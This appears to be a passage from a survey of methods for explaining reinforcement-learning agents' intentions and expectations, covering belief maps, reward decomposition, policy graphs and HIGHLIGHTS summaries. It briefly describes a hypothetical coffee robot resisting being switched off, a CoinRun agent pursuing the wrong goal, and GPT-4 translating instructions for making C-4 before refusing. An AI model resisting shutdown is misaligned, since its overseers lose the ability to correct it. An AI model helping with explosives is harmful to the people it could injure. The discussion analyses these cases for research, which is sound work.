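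Sometimes guaranteeing a single outcome would not change the agent's choice, but guaranteeing several together would. Suppose that going right brings two prizes worth 60 each and going left brings 50. If the agent were guaranteed one of the prizes whichever way it went, going left would be worth 110, still less than the 120 for going right. Guaranteeing both prizes would make going left worth 170, so the agent would switch. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to pass the test together if no smaller part of the set would pass alone. Without that condition, anyone could add an irrelevant outcome to the set and count it as intended.

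The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about the world. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted this outcome and caused it, but he didn't intend it, because he didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle.

A network's model of the world is hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also give a definition of intention based on behaviour. The experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. This test complements Heider's equifinality, in which Romeo climbs the wall if it is in his way. If he intends to reach Juliet, he should also stop climbing if she appears on his side.

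### Where the meanings come apart

An agent can foresee a side effect without intending it. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he expected both. Likewise, turning right at the junction might draw a second ghost out of its corner. A complete list of what the agent expects would include this, but the agent didn't intend it, because the left-hand path would be no better if the second ghost were guaranteed to move anyway.

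People sometimes judge a foreseen side effect to be intentional. Miller describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe in which a company chairman starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. 82% of participants said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the side effect was to help the environment, only 23% said that the chairman helped it intentionally. Readers of an explanation that lists expected outcomes might therefore mistake a harmful side effect for a goal, though Knobe's study concerned a person, not a machine.

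Equating intention with reward also fails in the opposite direction, because an agent can intend instrumental steps that earn no reward themselves. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. To do so, it must get beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off before it has finished. It intends each of these steps, because it could skip any step whose result was guaranteed. The same applies to the power pill. Suppose that the pill earns no points itself, and that the ghost follows Pacman whichever way he goes. Pacman still turns right, because catching the ghost is worth 77 and going left is worth 65. If the pill's effect were guaranteed, he could go left, eat the ordinary pills and catch the ghost as well, so he intends to eat the power pill.

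An agent trained to lose lives shows how expecting an outcome differs from pursuing it. Suppose the designers deduct one point for every step Pacman survives, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If he runs towards a ghost, it catches him after three steps, for a total of −2.7. If he runs away, it catches him after 20 steps, for a total of −8.8, so the agent runs towards the ghost. If capture after three steps were guaranteed, running away would also be worth −2.7 and the agent would have no reason to prefer running towards the ghost, so it intends to get caught. An ordinary agent cornered by two ghosts may expect capture just as firmly, but it does not intend capture, because every available move leads to it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intend an outcome that would be the same whatever it did. A description of the expected future could be identical for the two agents, and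 the life-losing agent's reward is defined without reference to ghosts. Some participants in the study by Towers and colleagues misjudged what such an agent was trying to do.

The clearest conflict between reward and aim comes from experiments by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test to this result. When the coin was directly in front of the agent, so that getting it was almost guaranteed, the agent kept going as before. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, even though training had rewarded it for doing so. Another agent, trained with coins in many positions, collected them wherever they were and stopped heading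 for the end. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is impractical.

### Is it only projection?

Viewers attributed goals to Heider and Simmel's shapes, which had none. So when someone says that a network wants a power pill, the statement may reflect only the speaker's habits. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against using words like "believes" and "intends" for AI systems for a related reason.

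De Graaf and Malle analysed people's explanations of what robots did. Thellman and de Graaf write in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that such research suggests people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans.

Gyevnar and colleagues made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above and asked 54 people to explain the movements of a blue car, which they called a self-driving car for half of the participants and just a car for the rest. Each participant answered four questions, in any order: what the car did, what its reasons were, what influenced it, and what would have made it act differently. Even among the descriptions of what the car did, 38% contained wording that suggested a purpose, such as "in order to". This figure came from a keyword search and may be somewhat too high, because more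 than half the matches for the main keywords were "wait to" or "allow to".

Another 382 people rated 986 of the explanations. The best predictor of a high quality rating was how much the rater thought the explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions. The same person gave both ratings, so liking an explanation in general could have raised both. Comparing explanations by the question their writers had answered avoids this problem, and it shows a smaller advantage for purpose. Answers about the car's reasons were rated higher than answers about what would have changed its behaviour, but so were answers about the influences on it, by almost the same margin.

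The ratings did not depend on whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that people treat machines and human drivers alike, because the questions that asked raters to judge quality all referred to a self-driving car. The study also did not ask anyone to predict what the car would do next, so it shows what people like in an explanation but not whether the explanation helps them predict the car's behaviour.

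Projection can also produce mistakes. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a human distracts a robot called Pepper and moves a ball from under one cup to another. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the human was deceiving it. Such a robot probably can't have beliefs about someone else's mind. Those who made this mistake were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later task about dividing resources, so the mistake may have affected how they treated it.

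The usual reply is that talk of intentions is justified to the extent that it predicts behaviour. Datteri (2025) notes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that, on one reading, Dennett took an instrumentalist view of the intentional stance, treating beliefs and desires as tools for prediction. On this view, someone who thinks Pacman's agent really wants the pill and someone who regards this as a figure of speech will predict the same moves. How people talk about robots doesn't settle whether they think robots actually have minds, and Datteri observes that few studies of human–robot interaction have examined this question.

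This reply gives us a way to reject bad projections. Anyone who thinks the robot saw through the trick should expect it to be wary of the same human next time, but a robot with no model of other minds won't be. However, simple systems can easily meet the standard. A thermostat switches the boiler off if a log fire warms the room, so under the behavioural test it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and they regard talk of intention as more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

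### Is prediction enough for faithfulness?

Predicting what an agent does in familiar situations is not enough to show what it intends. "It is after the coin" and "It is heading for the right-hand end" fit an ordinary CoinRun level equally well, and lead to different predictions only when someone moves the coin. The Ms. Pacman agent that ignored an extra pellet beside its old path also behaved more like William James's iron filings, which press against whatever blocks them from the magnet, than like his Romeo, who finds another way to Juliet.

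Suppose instead that an intention predicts the agent's behaviour when experimenters block its route, move the target or supply the outcome in advance. The agent's behaviour then depends on that outcome whether or not anyone is watching, so the intention is more than a useful way of talking. That dependence is most of what we mean when we say the agent acts "in order to" achieve the outcome, and in that respect the explanation is faithful.

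The behavioural test does not show how the network produces the behaviour. The network may look ahead to the pill and compare routes, or it may have a large stock of reactions that happen to lead there. The more varied the changes it copes with, the larger that stock would have to be. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent whose choices stay close to optimal under such changes must encode an approximate causal model of its environment. Ward and colleagues' own proof that the behavioural test matches the definition based on the agent's beliefs requires optimal choices under every change, and trained agents fall well short of that. For a typical game-playing network, then, an intention that survives a few tests is good evidence of what the agent is pursuing under similar changes, but little evidence of the computation behind it.

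The tests can also mislead, because guaranteeing an outcome may change something else that affects the agent's behaviour. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was, or changed how the model weighed helpfulness against harm. An experimenter who supplies a power pill's effect in advance has a similar problem, because the agent may be reacting to the ghosts' change of colour.

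### Saliency maps with a purpose

Some researchers have tried to add purpose to saliency maps. In *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2023) worked with agents that played Super Mario Bros using one network to choose actions and another to estimate the value of a state. They added a third, the Reasoner, which sorts each move into one of four purposes.

The training labels for the Reasoner come from two measurements. One is the gain from the move:

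G = w(v(s′) − v(s)) + (1 − w)r

Here v(s) and v(s′) are the estimated values of the states before and after the move, r is the reward, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The other measurement is how much the screen changed. The program compares each measurement with its average over a random half of the moves stored from recent play.

| | Large change on screen | Small change on screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
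| **High gain** | Breakout | Self-improvement |
| **Low gain** | Prospect | Hovering |

"Breakout" covers major progress such as defeating an opponent, and "prospect" covers moves that may help later. The Reasoner learns to predict a move's label from the difference between the screens before and after it. A gradient-based method then marks the regions that contributed to whichever label the user chooses. On one screen, a blur-based map highlighted a cloud for no obvious reason, while the Reasoner classified the move as a breakout and its map marked only a mushroom.

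An ordinary saliency map shows which regions matter, while this kind shows, more narrowly, which regions indicate progress. The labels also reflect something about behaviour. When Guo and colleagues made the agent's choices more random, the share of breakouts fell and the share of hovering rose. But the map shows the regions that mattered to the Reasoner, and the network that chose the action never uses the Reasoner's output. A mushroom could therefore be bright on the map without having influenced the move.

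The labels are also a poor guide to intention, because the program calculates them from what happened after the move. Suppose Pacman waits in a corridor and a ghost happens to turn away. The estimated value rises from 60 to 110 and there is no reward, so with w = 0.5 the gain is 25. If the average is 20 and little has changed on screen, the label is "self-improvement", even though the ghost would have turned away whatever Pacman did. A move towards a power pill that ends in capture could count as low gain even though the agent was trying to reach the pill. Guo and colleagues assume that every action is rational, which makes it natural to read a purpose into every result, including an accident like the one that killed Louis's uncle. To describe an intention, the label would have to depend on what the agent expected before it moved.

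## Computing what an agent expects to happen

A Q-value combines all the reward an agent expects into one number, so it doesn't show where or when the agent expects to receive it. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) keeps some of this information by adding a second table, called a belief map, to Q-learning. For each action in each state, the map records how often the agent expects to reach each state and action that might follow. It discounts later visits by the same factor that Q-learning applies to later rewards.

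### The belief map

The agent updates both tables after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a))

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′, so the upper line is the ordinary Q-learning rule. H(s, a) is a map over states and actions rather than a single number, and 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The lower line adds the visit the agent has just made instead of the reward it has just received.

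Suppose an agent makes two moves in a row and has no choice about either. The first earns nothing and the second earns 10 and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, and let α be 1, so that each update replaces the old estimate completely.

| | Map for move 1 (visits to moves 1 and 2) | Map for move 2 | Q(move 1) | Q(move 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one game | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 10 |
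| After two games | 1, 0.9 | 0, 1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first game, the agent updates move 1 before it has learned anything about move 2, so the map for move 1 contains only that move. In the second game, the agent adds move 2 to that map, discounted to 0.9. If we multiply each entry by the reward for that move and add the results, we get 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is the Q-value for move 1.

Yau and colleagues call a map consistent if this works for every state and action. Writing R for the table of rewards, and H · R for the sum of each entry in a map times the reward at that entry, the condition is:

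H(s, a) · R = Q(s, a)

They prove that the condition holds throughout training if both tables start at zero. The proof is by induction. At the start, both sides are zero. Now suppose that the condition holds for every entry before some update. After the update:

new H(s, a) · R = (1 − α) H(s, a) · R + α (1(s, a) · R + γ H(s′, a*) · R)

= (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a*))

= new Q(s, a)

The top line is the update rule for H, multiplied by the rewards. In the next line, each H · R becomes a Q-value by assumption, and 1(s, a) · R picks out the reward for the current move. No other entry has changed, so the condition still holds everywhere. (The published proof for Q-learning drops the γ in one line, but the proof for double Q-learning, a variant with two Q-tables, keeps it.)

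Picking out the reward in this way works only if a given move always earns the same amount. In blackjack, a player who sticks on 18 may win or lose. Yau and colleagues therefore added four states for the ways a hand can end (bust, won, drawn and lost) and attached the rewards to those states.

Consistency is a weaker property than accuracy, since even an untrained agent whose tables contain only zeros satisfies it. Consistency also doesn't constrain the map's entries for states without a reward. In the two-move game, the entry for move 1 could be 1 or 100 and the total would still be 9. The reason to trust such entries is that the update rule gives each visit the same weight that a reward there would have had in the Q-value.

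Peter Dayan introduced this quantity in 1993 as the successor representation, a way to reuse what an agent has learned when the rewards change. *SR-Reward* (2025) defines it for pairs of states and actions, exactly as in a belief map, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the same sum for turning expected visits into Q-values. Yau and colleagues added the guarantee that the map matches the agent's own Q-values, and the idea of showing the map to people as an explanation.

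### Subtracting one map from another

To explain why an agent preferred action a⁰ to action a¹, Yau and colleagues subtract one map from the other:

G = H(s, a⁰) − H(s, a¹)

At the Ms. Pacman junction, the map for going right has 0.81 at the power pill and 0.39 at the ghost. The map for going left has 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on at the ten ordinary pills. Subtracting the left map from the right map gives positive values at the power pill and the ghost and negative values at the ordinary pills. Multiplying these values by the points for each item and adding the results gives 40.5 + 77.5 − 65 = 53, which is the difference between the two Q-values, 118 and 65.

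Their main example is Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi drives around a small grid with obstacles, picks up a passenger at one marked place and drops them off at another. They drew each map on the grid, colouring squares yellow if the agent expected to cross them empty and green if it expected to cross them with the passenger. Early in a trip, several possible routes overlapped, including the way out and the way back. As the taxi got closer to its goal, the routes narrowed to a single shortest path.

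To contrast the best and second-best actions, they drew the map for each, the squares that one action favoured over the other, and the overlap. This showed useful information that a pair of Q-values would not. In one state, the two actions led to different but equally good routes. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

Subtraction also removes some outcomes that the agent expects but does not intend. If two ghosts have cornered Pacman, capture appears in the maps for all his moves and largely cancels out. But if only one move would draw a second ghost out of its corner, that side effect remains after subtraction. Weighting each entry by its reward would remove the side effect, but would also remove unrewarded steps that the agent intends, such as eating a power pill that earns no points itself.

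### Can anyone recover the map afterwards?

Yau and colleagues argue that the map has to come from training, because nobody can reconstruct it from an agent that learned only Q-values. In the counterexample they use as proof, an agent starts at a fork and can go up or down, with no reward for either. Either way, it then chooses between an action that earns 2 and one that earns 1, with no discounting. Going up and going down both have a Q-value of 2, so someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 cannot tell which route the agent expects to take.

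This does show that a Q-value doesn't determine which future the agent expects, and the point doesn't depend on ties. Without discounting, a Q-value of 10 could stand for one large pill now or ten small ones later. Yau and colleagues conclude that "no post-hoc method could generate such explanations", but that doesn't follow, because an investigator usually has more information than one Q-value. Someone who has the full Q-table and knows where each move leads can see that going up takes the agent to the upper place, where it will choose the action worth 2. The same reasoning works for going down. Only the choice at the fork is left open, and the agent breaks ties there arbitrarily, so it has no settled expectation to recover.

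An investigator who can run the trained agent in a simulator doesn't need the Q-values, because they can play the game out many times from the same state and count how often the agent goes to each place. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) also did without a model of the environment by training separate predictors for an agent that had already finished learning. Neither approach can recover the experiences that shaped the agent's estimates, so that part of the impossibility claim still holds.

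### Playing the future out

Two years before the belief map, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, had based explanations on simulation. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user wants to know why it goes up and then right, instead of right as far as the wall and then up. The method has four steps:

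1. Construct a policy that follows the user's suggestion by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the suggested actions. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so this policy gradually returns to the agent's own.
2. Play out both policies using a model of how the environment responds to each action.
3. Translate the states along each path into concepts that people have named, such as being next to the monster. Classifiers trained for the purpose do this.
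4. List the consequences of the agent's policy that do not occur under the user's.

Ruggeri and colleagues object that the method considers only the most likely path. In their version of Taxi, traffic gives each move a one in ten chance of failing. The most likely ten-move trip has no delays, but this happens only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). They also object that the method needs a fully known model of the environment. This is too strong, since van der Waa and colleagues allow for a learned model. They also allow for a set of possible paths when outcomes are random.

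Small errors in a learned model accumulate with each simulated step. The model also has to produce the same kind of input that the agent normally receives, and *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives camera images in real driving as a case where this may be too hard.

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which one helped them understand the agent better. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's strategy, not just its next action, and that gave plenty of information. The researchers point out that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid. The study measured only preferences and did not ask participants to predict anything.

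### When the map and the simulation disagree

A belief map shows what the agent came to expect during training, which can be quite different from what it will do in a simulation.

Yau and colleagues compared two blackjack agents, one well trained and the other trained on a small, fixed collection of recorded hands. With a hand worth 7 and the dealer showing a 5, the poorly trained agent overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, so it tended to stick too early.

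For example, a player with 12 goes bust on the next card only if it is a ten or a face card, which has a probability of 4 in 13, or 31%. Suppose the agent's training data contains ten cards drawn on a hand of 12, six of which were tens or face cards. Its map will then give a probability of about 60% for going bust on the next card, while a simulation of the same move will give about 31%. The map is needed to explain why the agent sticks on 12, and the simulation to predict what would happen if it took a card.

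In cartpole, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced, the disagreement had a different source. The agent received its position, angle and speeds only as rough categories, with 162 possible combinations. Rerunning the simulation from the same start gave exactly the same motion every time, but the belief map was spread over many states. Yau and colleagues think the map spread out because the task is chaotic, so tiny differences that the agent cannot detect lead to different futures. The simulation forecasts better here if the exact starting position is known, while the map better shows how uncertain the agent's own estimate was.

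They list other causes of disagreement, including biases in the learning algorithm and an environment that has changed since training. If someone builds a wall across the taxi's usual route, the map will still show the old route. A map can also lag behind the agent's own policy. If the agent learns a better turn at one junction and never revisits the states leading up to it, the maps for those earlier states will still include the old turn. Their Q-values will too, because the two tables always match. A belief map is therefore a forecast made in training, and it may be out of date when a reader uses it to predict behaviour.

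In their work on Shapley values, Beechey and colleagues draw a related distinction between explaining an outcome and explaining a prediction of that outcome, and they use a separate calculation for each.

### Deep networks and large state spaces

The guarantee of consistency does not hold for deep networks. A network starts with random weights, so the map and the Q-values are initially inconsistent and the induction has no base case. Yau and colleagues trained a second network to produce the belief map of a DQN agent, and found that the contrasts in Taxi were fuzzier but similar. They warn that with a DQN the method could attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and that people might then make unnecessary or harmful corrections.

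The other limit is the size of the belief maps. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, which makes 3,000 state-action pairs. An ordinary Q-table has one entry per pair, but a complete set of belief maps has 3,000 × 3,000, or nine million. Ms. Pacman has too many possible screens to list, so a map over all of them is impossible. A common solution is to replace individual states with features and predict how much of each feature the agent will encounter. Yau and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using concepts that people already have, so that a chess program could explain a move by saying that it leads to a pinned knight.

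Their paper contains no user study, so it does not show whether people who see a belief map predict the agent's behaviour any better. Its evidence consists of pictures from three small problems and a numerical check that the maps reproduce the Q-values.

### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

Belief maps divide a Q-value among future states. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, had divided it among kinds of reward:

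Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The sum runs over the kinds of reward c. In Ms. Pacman, these might be ordinary pills, power pills and ghosts.

The agent learns each part separately, by moving Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺), where r_c is the reward of kind c and a⁺ is the action with the highest total value, not the highest value for kind c. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with this choice of a⁺ and with tables instead of networks, the parts converge to the correct values for the policy the agent follows.

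An earlier method calculated each part as if the agent would next take the action that was best for that part alone. On a grid with gold bars and treasure, an agent trained this way stood directly below the treasure and kept pushing against a wall until the episode ended. The method calculated the "gold" part as if the agent would fetch the gold next, and the "treasure" part as if it would take the treasure next. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode and ruled out the gold, so waiting always looked better. The parts still added up to the number the agent acted on, but they did not describe what it was going to do. A decomposition can therefore add up correctly and still mislead someone who uses it for prediction.

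The method explains a choice between two actions by subtracting the expected reward of one from that of the other, separately for each kind of reward. For going right rather than left at the Ms. Pacman junction, the differences are +40.5 for the power pill, +77.5 for the ghost and −65 for the ordinary pills. This list gets long when there are many kinds of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the ghost is enough, since 77.5 is more than 65. Only the ghost passed the previous section's test for intention too, but that test used a different threshold, requiring an outcome to be worth at least the 53-point gap between the two actions.

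The researchers tried the method on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land safely. They found that the agents based their decisions almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, extra points for things like approaching the landing pad slowly, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. They also found large positive values for parts of the reward that could only be negative, and traced the error to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. These findings would be useful to a developer. Anderson and colleagues used their strategy game to test whether the same charts help people without technical training.

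### Splitting the Q-value by time

The kinds of reward say nothing about when the rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, who later ran the goal-identification study, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. Split by time step, they look like this:

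| | Now | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, and the drone goes down because the coins come sooner.

To produce such a list, the network needs one output for each of the next N steps and one for all later steps. During training, the target for the first output is the reward the agent has just received. The target for each later output comes from the list for the next state, shifted by one place, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move. Towers and colleagues also tried training the outputs on their total alone, but the outputs did not converge to the right values because, as in the fork example, many different lists add up to the same Q-value.

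The method works on much larger problems than Taxi. Towers and colleagues took DQN agents that could already play Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, and retrained them with the extra outputs. In Ms. Pacman, for example, the retrained agent scored 2,756, compared with 2,433 for the original (counting each reward as at most 1). Training was about 10% slower.

The results were easy to relate to the games. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. In Breakout, saliency maps for an agent's individual outputs highlighted the ball for the next reward and mostly the bricks for a reward 40 steps away. In Seaquest, the submarine game, firing now instead of waiting brought a reward forward slightly and made no difference after that. However, these are examples the researchers chose, not tests with people.

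The charts also don't distinguish between kinds of reward. DQN agents cap each reward at 1, so a pill worth 10 points and a ghost worth 200 both count as 1. The chart for the junction would show that Pacman expects a reward on the third step and another on the tenth, but not whether each comes from a pill or a ghost.

Ruggeri and colleagues' method can fill this gap because it predicts named events. It estimates the probability of each event at each future step. In their version of Taxi, the car also uses fuel. With 10 units, the method predicted that the car would pick up the passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it predicted that the car would refuel first and reach the passenger only after about 18 steps. Most explanations of a single move don't give enough information to work out a general rule, but someone who sees these two charts side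 by side can infer that the car refuels when it has fewer than 10 units and apply that rule to new situations.

Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predictions with exact probabilities and describe them as accurate. The average errors were tiny, but the largest, depending on the event, were 12 to 28 percentage points for actions that the agent chose and 20 to 78 points for actions that it did not choose. A contrastive explanation needs predictions for both kinds of action, so it could be badly wrong in a few states.

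### Inferring intentions from recordings

All these methods need access to the agent or its training. But *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the investigator can only watch the agent. The paper demonstrates its method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver onion soup.

The investigator starts by recording the agent and describing each state with a few simple statements, such as "holding a dish" or "the pot is ready". Counting how often the agent takes each action in each of these simplified states, and what happens next, gives a graph of its behaviour. The investigator then proposes some desires that the agent might have. A desire d consists of a set of states and an action to take there, for example delivering soup when holding it in front of the counter. The agent's intention to fulfil the desire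 from state s is the probability that it will go on to do so:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state)

The sum covers every path in the graph from s to a state where the agent can fulfil the desire, and a_d is the action that fulfils it. If the result is above a threshold the investigator chooses, the method attributes the intention to the agent. A low threshold explains more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the explanations will be wrong.

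In one Overcooked state, a cook holding a dish faced a pot of finished soup, and the graph gave a probability of 0.82 that the cook would deliver the soup. To explain how the cook would do this, the method returned a plan to take the soup, move right, move down and hand it over. To explain why an agent takes an action, the method looks for a desire that the action makes the agent more likely to fulfil.

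The method can find only desires that someone has already proposed. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues proposed three for Overcooked, but in one kitchen, one of the agents was never in a position to fulfil any of them, so the method did not explain its behaviour.

A high probability of an outcome also does not show that the agent intends it, as the previous section defined intention. A cornered Pacman is very likely to get caught, so anyone who listed getting caught as a desire would wrongly conclude that Pacman intends it.

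### What each method needs

| Method | Source | What someone has to train | Model of the environment | What people have to name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief map | Yau and colleagues | The agent, with the map alongside | Not needed | Nothing, but the states must be few and easy to draw |
| Expected consequences | van der Waa and colleagues | Classifiers, and the environment model if none exists | Needed | States and outcomes |
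| Reward decomposition | Juozapaitis and colleagues | The agent, with its reward split up | Not needed | Kinds of reward |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Towers and colleagues | The agent again, starting from its trained version | Not needed | Nothing |
| Temporal policy decomposition | Ruggeri and colleagues | A predictor for each event | Not needed, but the data must include actions the agent would not choose | Events |
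| Policy graph | Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues | Nothing | Not needed | Features of states, and possible desires |

A developer can meet any of these requirements, at least in a game. An outside auditor who has only recordings is limited to the policy graph and, if the recordings are varied enough, sometimes event predictors. Methods that need less access to the agent tend to need more input from people, and that input limits what the explanation can contain.

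### Newer work on extracting intentions

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applied policy graphs to recordings of real driving. At one moment, a car's intention to keep to its lane was 0.993. This value is of limited help in predicting the car's next action, because braking, accelerating and going straight on would all serve that intention. In a later scene, the car was moving slowly on a lane divider and braked, although accelerating and turning right would have been the best way to change lanes. The paper suggests that braking probably served another desire that was not on the list.

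Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, identifies the more basic problem that the probability combines how hard an agent is trying with how easy the task is. Suppose one Pacman agent turns towards a ghost 80% of the time and catches it half of those times, while another turns towards it 40% of the time and catches it every time it does. Both have an intention of 0.4. Montese therefore also calculates a "potential intention", the highest probability the agent could reach if it chose every action with the aim of catching the ghost. This is 0.5 for the first agent, which is already doing nearly all it can, and 1 for the second, which could try much harder.

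The cornered Pacman would still be a problem, since his actual and potential probabilities of capture are both close to 1. Calculating the lowest probability he could achieve would solve this, because it would also be close to 1, showing that he had no real choice. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which looks for evidence of intentional behaviour in agents, starts from a full model of the environment's probabilities. An investigator can use such a model to calculate both the highest and lowest probabilities, whereas recordings may not include the actions that would have led to them.

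*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) approximates the policy with a decision tree and infers a possible intention from the rules that led to the action. In one example from a search-and-rescue game, an engineer's current state fits both the aim of clearing rubble as soon as possible and the aim of exploring unvisited rooms. The two aims lead to different moves later, so an explanation that gives the wrong one will mislead.

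An agent may also have several intentions at once. Montese describes a self-driving car that is changing lanes and brakes when another vehicle cuts in. The car was trying both to change lanes and to stay safe, and it gave up the lane change for safety. According to Montese, existing methods assume a single goal or pick the most probable ones, and none can explain how an agent weighs several intentions against each other. Montese is still developing a method that can.

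## Summarising a strategy by showing selected behaviour

Someone who has to choose between two agents, or decide when to take over from one, needs a global explanation. Simply watching an agent can take too long, because most of what it does is routine. A viewer might watch a self-driving car wait in traffic for an hour and give up before it meets a pedestrian.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) treats summarising a strategy as a selection problem. Given recordings of an agent, the task is to choose k clips, each showing l consecutive states and the agent's actions in them, so that someone who watches only those clips gets a sense of the whole policy. The number of clips is capped because viewers have limited time and attention. Amir and Amir compare the result to the videos sports scouts compile of a player's best moments, except that they also want to include the agent's failures.

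### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, measures the importance of a state by the gap between the agent's best and worst options there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A wrong move does more harm when the gap is larger. At the Ms. Pacman junction, where going right was worth 118 and going left 65, the importance is 53. In an empty corridor, where turning back wastes only a few steps, it might be 2. The measure comes from research on agents that teach other agents, where it helped choose when to give advice.

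The algorithm works as follows:

1. Let the agent play, and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
2. While the summary has fewer than k clips, add a clip of the current state.
3. Once the summary is full, compare the current state with the least important one in the summary. If the current state is more important, replace that clip.
4. Save the surrounding context as well. In the experiments, each clip had 40 states: 29 before the important state, the state itself and 10 after it.
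5. After adding a clip, ignore roughly the next 50 states so that clips don't overlap.
6. Stop after 50 games.

Suppose the summary holds five clips with importance scores of 90, 75, 60, 40 and 30. A new state with a score of 55 replaces the clip with a score of 30, but a new state with a score of 25 is not added.

Choosing clips during the game saves time and memory, but the algorithm can miss more important moments. If Pacman passes a fairly important junction and has a much narrower escape 20 steps later, the escape falls within the stretch that the algorithm ignores after the junction and comes too late to appear in the junction's clip. Huber and colleagues later avoided this by recording 10,000 steps first and then picking states in order of importance.

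The most important states may also all be alike. Five clips of Pacman slipping past a ghost in the same corner would fill the summary but show only one skill. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares a new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the least important one. If the new state with importance 55 most resembles the clip at 60, the algorithm discards the new state and keeps the clip at 30 because that clip shows something different. However, two similar clips can both remain if they enter while the summary is still filling up.

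### Changing the measure of importance

At a crossroads, the agent has four possible moves, of which three are about equally good and the fourth leads into a ghost. In an escape state, it also has four moves, but one is clearly better than the rest.

| State | Q-values | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossroads | 10, 9, 8, 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Escape | 10, 6, 6, 5 | 5 | 4 |

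The original measure ranks the crossroads higher because the worst mistake there does more harm, while the gap between the two best moves ranks the escape higher because any mistake there does serious harm. A clip of the escape is arguably better evidence of skill, since an agent moving at random would avoid the ghost at the crossroads three times out of four but would find the best escape route only one time in four.

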